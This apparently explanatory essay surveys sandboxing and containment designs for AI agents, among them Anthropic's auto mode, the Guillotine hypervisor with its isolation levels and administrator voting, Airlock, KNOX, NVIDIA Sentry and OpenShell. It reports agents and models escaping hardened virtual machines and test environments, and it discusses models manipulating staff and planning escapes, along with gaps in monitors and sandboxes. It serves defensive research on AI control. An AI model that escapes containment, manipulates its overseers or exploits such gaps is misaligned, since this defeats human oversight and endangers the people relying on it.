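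Auto mode gives the decision to a model instead. By Anthropic's figures, the model blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of "overeager" actions, in which the agent does more than it should. If an agent ran 1,000 commands and ten were overeager, auto mode would block about eight of the ten and about four harmless commands. Anthropic therefore describes it as one layer of defence inside a sandbox, not a substitute for one.

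### Whether a sandbox saves effort

Vendors reply that a good sandbox reduces a developer's work. Docker argues that users become the bottleneck when they must approve actions, but with a sandbox they can give directions, leave, and return to finished code that passes its tests. Docker is promoting its own product, but other companies reason similarly. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* explains that the company chose a sandbox over very detailed lists of permitted commands so that agents could work with fewer interruptions. If this is right, developers have a selfish reason to accept containment, which the 2017 guidelines didn't rely on.

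If a developer sees 100 approval prompts a day and spends ten seconds on each, removing 84 of them saves 14 minutes a day. After about nine working days, that would make up for two hours spent configuring the sandbox. Limits that are too tight would reduce this saving. Wiesen considered this when designing Codex's Windows sandbox, because an agent that could write to too few places would constantly ask for approval.

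Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* rates Claude Code's built-in sandbox as minimal effort to set up on a Mac and low effort on Linux, but insufficient for fully unattended work because it covers only shell commands. Containers suit unattended work but take medium effort or more, and a virtual machine takes high effort. Anthropic's wrapper for the whole agent takes little effort, but it is still a preview and its configuration may change. Anthropic's cloud sessions need no set-up, but they require a subscription and moving the project to Anthropic's servers.

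Anthropic also tells people who use the wrapper for unattended work to review the writable folders afterwards, in case the agent has changed Claude Code's settings there.

People may also offset the added safety by giving agents more to do. If a sandbox halves the chance that a task causes damage, but the developer then runs four times as many tasks, the expected number of accidents doubles. Anthropic's engineers say that a tight perimeter lets people relax their oversight. Relaxing oversight is reasonable if the perimeter holds, but it leaves fewer people watching when the perimeter fails.

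### Conveniences that widen access

Prasakis lists SideKernel's design goals and the risks accepted for each. For convenience, SideKernel automatically shares the current folder, which lets the agent read, change or destroy everything in it. It also forwards ports automatically, which lets a malicious agent expose harmful services to the host. Prasakis accepts the folder sharing because it matches what users expect, since an agent running directly on the host would have the same access to that folder.

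The list is probably too short. SideKernel's save command keeps installed packages and settings for later sandboxes, which addresses one of the most common complaints in the survey. But it also keeps any changes an agent has made to tamper with a package, so it works against the secure reset that Babcock and colleagues wanted in 2016. SideKernel asks for approval on the host before it fetches files from outside the shared folder or reopens the network, but Prasakis describes no such step for saving. The clipboard is another channel, since a user might copy a command from the agent's session into a terminal on the host.

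Other products involve similar trade-offs. OpenAI published a configuration, when describing its own use of Codex, that makes the folder holding a developer's projects writable. This reduces the number of approvals needed when a task involves several projects, but it also lets an agent working on one project alter the others.

Some conveniences widen access much less. SideKernel keeps Claude's login outside the sandbox and has a proxy add it to requests, so the user has to sign in only once. Claude Code can give sandboxed commands a placeholder for a secret key, which its proxy replaces with the real key only in requests to approved addresses. The proxy has to decrypt the traffic to do this, which is still an experimental feature, and on a Mac the placeholders work for environment variables but not for files. NVIDIA recommends narrow allowlists because they reduce interruptions and approval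 fatigue. These measures all take more engineering than opening a folder or a port, but whoever adapts the sandbox can do most of that work once for all its users.

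## Proposals to build new isolation for AI

Coding agents, cloud sandboxes and training fleets all rely on kernels, hypervisors and processors designed for ordinary programs. In *GUILLOTINE*, Mickens, Radway and Netravali (2025) argue that these are not suitable for the most powerful AI models. They propose a new hypervisor on new processors, with physical kill switches and laws that require dangerous models to run on it.

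Cloud companies use hypervisors to let many customers share a machine, and much of the weakness comes from this sharing. A guest and its hypervisor take turns on the same processor core and leave traces in its caches, which side channels can reveal. Fixing individual bugs doesn't end the sharing, but a hypervisor that ran only AI models could. It could also omit a lot of code, so it might be simpler than any adapted design. The 2017 argument for adapting old tools is weaker if the new system has far less code that could contain bugs.

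Guillotine is meant to contain a deployed model that may be actively malicious. It particularly aims to stop such a model from studying its sandbox to plan an escape, and from improving itself without limit. The 2025 paper conceded that its discussion was speculative because no AGI existed yet. Later evidence has strengthened the case for the proposal. Trail of Bits found an off-the-shelf virtual machine insufficient against a model with strong hacking skills, and OpenAI's strongest models escaped hardened virtual machines.

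### Separate cores and monitored ports

A Guillotine machine has model cores, which run the model's software, and hypervisor cores, which run the hypervisor. The hypervisor cores have their own memory and caches, with no physical connection to the model cores. An ordinary virtual machine relies on the hypervisor to set up address tables correctly so that the guest can't read the host's memory. Guillotine's physical separation makes such tables unnecessary.

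The hypervisor cores can pause a model core, read and change its memory, run it one instruction at a time, wipe its caches or switch it off. They can also stop the model from creating new executable memory, so it can't add code to itself while running.

Mickens and colleagues call each channel between the model and the outside world a port. Suppose the model needs a document from a database:

1. Software on a model core writes the request into a small area of memory that it shares with the hypervisor, then sends an interrupt.
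2. A hypervisor core reads the request, logs it and decides whether to allow it.
3. If the request is acceptable, the hypervisor operates the network card itself.
4. The hypervisor puts the answer in the shared memory and interrupts the model core.

With passthrough, the hypervisor can't monitor each request to a device. Ports let it record everything that goes in or out and send it to a detector that looks for misbehavior. The hardware also limits how often a model core can interrupt, so the model can't overwhelm the hypervisor with requests.

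The hypervisor's code can stay small because it doesn't simulate devices for the model or divide cores among guests. Mickens and colleagues want developers to verify this code formally. If it still hits an internal error, the machine shuts down.

### Six levels and seven administrators

Staff can usually pause or delete an ordinary virtual machine, but only if the hypervisor still carries out their commands. Guillotine adds physical measures in case the hypervisor stops doing so.

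| Level | The model's ports | The machine |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Open, with monitoring | Running |
| Probation | Restricted, or open with extra logging | Running |
| Severed | Closed | Running, so that staff can examine the model |
| Offline | Closed | Switched off, with network and power cables disconnected |
| Decapitation | Closed | Switched off, with cables damaged so that staff must replace them |
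| Immolation | Closed | Destroyed, for example by fire or flooding |

The hypervisor can move the machine to a stricter isolation level but never to a looser one. Seven administrators can change the level in either direction through a separate console. At least five must agree to loosen the restrictions, and at least three to tighten them. The console and the hypervisor cores also exchange regular signals, and the machine goes offline if the signals stop.

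The voting rule protects against a model that manipulates staff, which Babcock and colleagues thought no sandbox could prevent. A model would have to win over five administrators to gain more freedom. It would also need five to block tighter restrictions, because any three of the others could order them. If it had an independent one-in-ten chance with each administrator, it would win over five or more about once in 5,700 attempts. But administrators work together, and one persuasive message could convince several of them, so their decisions would not be independent.

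Babcock and colleagues had doubted that competing groups would choose heavy containment. In the last part of their proposal, Mickens and colleagues call for a law requiring it for models that pose a systemic risk, with inspectors who visit data centers and check that the kill switches work. As an incentive, they suggest reducing a company's liability for harm if it followed the rules.

### What Guillotine borrows

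Most of the parts are old. The ports resemble those of Mach, an operating system kernel from the 1980s. Apple already locks executable memory to protect its devices' kernels, and the iPhone's security processor filters interrupts. Companies use hardware security modules to require several people's approval for sensitive actions. The inspections follow those for nuclear arms treaties and for the companies that issue website certificates.

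Mickens and colleagues point to seL4 and mC2 as examples of verified hypervisors. seL4 is a microkernel, a very small kernel that leaves most of an operating system's work to ordinary programs, and it can serve as a hypervisor. According to Mickens and colleagues, these projects showed that developers can prove a hypervisor free of buffer overflows, memory leaks and functions that never finish.

Such a proof starts from a specification, which is a precise statement of what the code must do. For example, it might include the rule that a guest can never write to memory the operator hasn't assigned to it. The developers then construct a computer-checked mathematical argument that every possible run of the code obeys the specification, whereas testing can only try some of the runs.

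The original seL4 proof, from 2009, assumed that the compiler, the hand-written assembly code and the hardware were correct. A proof whose specification leaves out caches doesn't rule out data leaks through them. Guillotine's separate cores would narrow that gap, but its designers would have to show that the new chip has no flaws. The proof also doesn't cover how the operator configures the system, such as which connections are open.

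### Testing the proposal

The 2025 paper on Guillotine describes a design but includes no prototype, measurements or attempts to break it. Mickens and colleagues acknowledge that Guillotine would raise the cost of running a model, but they give no figure.

Graphics processors (GPUs) are the hardest part. Guillotine treats a GPU as one more device behind a port, but GPUs do most of a model's computation. Suppose a model takes 20 milliseconds to produce a token and sends the GPU 500 requests in that time. If checking each request adds 10 microseconds, the token would take 25 milliseconds, a quarter longer. Ten microseconds is only a rough guide, since it is roughly what Abdollahi and colleagues measured for an exchange of signals between two virtual machines on a development board. Combining requests into batches would save time but make each request harder to judge.

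The hypervisor also has to operate the GPU. Including the huge graphics driver would make the hypervisor much too large to verify easily. Leaving the driver on the model cores would keep the hypervisor small, but it would then have to check low-level requests, as gVisor's filter does, and a harmful request might look normal.

Guillotine's rule against cooperation between models causes another problem when a model is too large for one machine. Each Guillotine hypervisor identifies itself in its network certificate and refuses connections from other Guillotine hypervisors, but the parts of a model split across machines have to exchange data constantly. Either the rule needs exceptions or one hypervisor has to control many machines, and the design describes only one machine's cores.

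Even a perfect implementation of Guillotine would depend on its detector. At the standard level, the model can send any output that the detector doesn't flag, including a persuasive message to its user. Mickens and colleagues say the detector must be trustworthy, but they treat it as a black box and only sketch how it might work. The design also covers only models that have finished training, not the training runs in which a model first acquires dangerous skills.

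It is not clear who would review all this. Regulators would sign the certificates and inspect the buildings, but few have staff who can examine a processor's design. Chip companies usually keep those designs secret, which would make outside review harder than it is for Linux. Replacing chips that contain a mistake can also take years.

Some parts of Guillotine don't need new chips, though. A laboratory could put the voting rule, the one-way tightening, the regular signals and a remotely operated power switch around an existing hypervisor.

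Guillotine would still need ordinary sandboxes. If a model core can't create executable memory, an agent can't compile and run a program there. The agent would have to send its code through a port to another computer, and that computer would need a sandbox such as gVisor or a microVM.

### Replies and later designs

In *Rethinking AI Hypervisors for Modern ML Workloads*, Edera, which sells a hypervisor, called Guillotine's containment methods extreme but agreed that Guillotine raises important questions about securing hypervisors for machine learning. *Governed MCP* (2026), which proposes kernel-level checks on an agent's tools, presents Guillotine as complementary and recommends a hypervisor for anyone facing a sophisticated attacker. It also mistakenly describes Guillotine as designed for ordinary processors, with custom chips as a later step. Guillotine's isolation depends on special processors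 from the start.

Airlock, by Abdollahi and colleagues, is closer to practical use than Guillotine. It follows the same main principle, that an agent must not be able to reach the software that supervises it, but relies on an Arm feature for protected virtual machines. The agent's virtual machine has two working routes to the outside, one for network connections and one for files, and both lead to the supervisor's virtual machine. An agent that takes over its own kernel still has to send every request through the supervisor.

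No processor with the Arm feature was commercially available at the time, so the researchers who tested Airlock imitated the feature on a small development board. They gave an agent 12 tasks, six times each. The average task took 91.4 seconds with Airlock, 7% longer than the 85.7 seconds it took without it. Data moved between the agent and supervisor at less than half the usual speed, but this had little effect on task times because the agent spent most of its time waiting for the model.

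Airlock can also copy its log to an outside ledger that accepts new entries but never changes old ones. Each new encrypted web connection waits about a quarter of a second for the ledger to record it, which lengthens the average task by another 4%. An attacker who later takes over the supervisor can't erase the record of how it happened. This brings Airlock closer than most sandboxes to the accurate logs that Babcock and colleagues wanted.

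The experiments measured Airlock's speed, while its security is supported by a written analysis. The supervisor's virtual machine contains a whole Linux kernel, which has to be trustworthy. The agent and the supervisor also share hardware, so Abdollahi and colleagues accept that an agent might still leak information through shared parts of the processor. The GPU problem didn't arise because the model ran on OpenAI's servers.

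*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) includes the GPU in its isolation. It starts from the European Union's AI Act, which requires each member state to set up at least one "regulatory sandbox", a supervised program for testing AI systems before they go on sale. The Act doesn't specify the technology. KNOX runs the agent's control software in a virtual machine protected by Intel processors, and the model on an NVIDIA H100 GPU in confidential mode.

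For each task, KNOX lists the expected tool calls, the permitted system calls and the laws that apply. A monitor blocks any action that doesn't match the list, and the hardware signs a record that several regulators can check independently. Duddu and colleagues measured an overhead of less than 1%. KNOX provides part of the remote auditing that Guillotine's designers wanted, on chips that companies can already buy. But it is designed for a milder threat than a model trying to escape. It assumes that the models come from trusted public sources and that an attacker can only plant misleading material in outside sources that the agent reads.

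NVIDIA's Sentry is the closest commercial counterpart to Guillotine's hypervisor cores. NVIDIA announced it in September 2026, after several laboratories reported agents breaking out of test environments. NVIDIA (2026) describes Sentry as software on BlueField-4, a separate processor that handles a server's network traffic and sits on the agent's only path to the model. Sentry inspects what the agent and the model send each other and can examine the memory of the agent's container or microVM from outside. NVIDIA promises that Sentry can cut off an agent within milliseconds.

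An attacker who controls the server's main processor would still have to break into BlueField-4 to disable Sentry. Unlike Guillotine, Sentry supervises the agent rather than the computers that run the model. NVIDIA built Sentry's proxy on Envoy, an established open-source program.

### New layers around old isolation

Many developers take a middle position, keeping mature isolation and writing new software around it to manage policies, credentials and monitoring. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents on Kubernetes, calls gVisor and Kata Containers the "mature options" for running an agent's code. It adds rules about what agents may do to the cluster. For instance, an agent may not delete a running program directly and must propose the change for review.

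OpenShell, the open-source program that Airlock adapted, is a fuller example. According to NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works*, it integrates with existing infrastructure "instead of replacing" it. An operator can create its sandboxes with Docker, Podman, Kubernetes or microVMs. According to NVIDIA's installation instructions, the microVMs use KVM on Linux and Apple's hypervisor on a Mac, with QEMU for sandboxes that need a GPU. Inside each sandbox, Landlock and seccomp confine the agent.

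NVIDIA wrote the parts that control what an agent can do. A gateway manages the sandboxes and their policies, and a supervisor handles each agent's requests. When an agent tries to download a package, the supervisor checks which program made the request, where it wants to connect and what the policy permits. The supervisor can let a program read from a service but not write to it. The rules for files and processes stay fixed until someone creates a new sandbox, but operators can change the network rules while the agent runs.

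OpenShell also has a policy prover, which uses formal logic to check whether a policy stays within limits the organization has set. If it doesn't, the prover gives an example of an action that would exceed them. This could catch mistakes in the policy, which even a verified hypervisor would enforce. But the prover examines only the policy and has to assume that the kernel or hypervisor enforces it. seL4's proof covers the enforcing code, so a careful operator would want both.

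The design has already moved closer to Guillotine's. In May 2026, OpenShell's supervisor ran inside the same sandbox as the agent, but by October NVIDIA described it as completely separate from the sandbox. Airlock gives the supervisor its own protected virtual machine, and Sentry adds a watchdog on its own processor. Each change adds a barrier between the agent and the software that controls it, and none requires replacing Linux or KVM.

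The new layers don't cover everything. *Layered sandboxing for AI agents* (Geiger, 2026), from Red Hat, combines OpenShell with the company's sandboxed containers because each leaves gaps that the other helps to close. The layers are also new code that handles whatever a hostile agent sends, and Anthropic's failures came from components of this kind. OpenShell is less than a year old, although outsiders can inspect its code.

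### A test for adapting against building

Most real systems mix old and new parts, so calling a whole product "adapted" or "new" isn't very informative. It is more useful to ask, for each boundary, which component enforces it and how long outsiders have examined that component. *SideKernel* similarly sorts sandboxes by where the security boundary lies.

One way to find the component that enforces a boundary is to imagine that all the newly written code fails. If the program still can't cross the boundary, the developers have adapted an existing barrier; otherwise, they have built a new one, even if they reused many existing parts around it. By this test, Sandlock's folder rules are adapted and its address rules are new.

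| Boundary | What enforces it | Outside examination | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenShell: which files an agent can open | Landlock, in the Linux kernel | Several years | Adapted |
| OpenShell: which websites it can contact | NVIDIA's supervisor | Less than a year | New |
| Airlock: keeping the agent away from the supervisor | Arm's protected virtual machines, with modified firmware | Very little | Mostly new |
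| KNOX: which actions an agent can take | Its own monitor | Very little | New |
| Guillotine: keeping the model away from the hypervisor | Processors that don't exist yet | None beyond the written design | New |

A component's years of use are evidence of its security only if people attacked it in the role it will now have. This is why years of use were weak evidence that OpenAI's package service was secure. The amount of effort spent attacking a component also matters, now that models can search code cheaply. A small new proxy that several laboratories have attacked for months may deserve more trust than an old program that nobody has attacked.

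No existing processor separates a model from its hypervisor as Guillotine would, so anyone who needs that separation has to build it. A new part is a reason to invite attacks early and to keep an older barrier around that part in the meantime, but not to reject the design. For example, a new proxy can run in its own microVM behind a firewall that permits only the approved addresses, so an attacker who takes over the proxy still has to get past the firewall.
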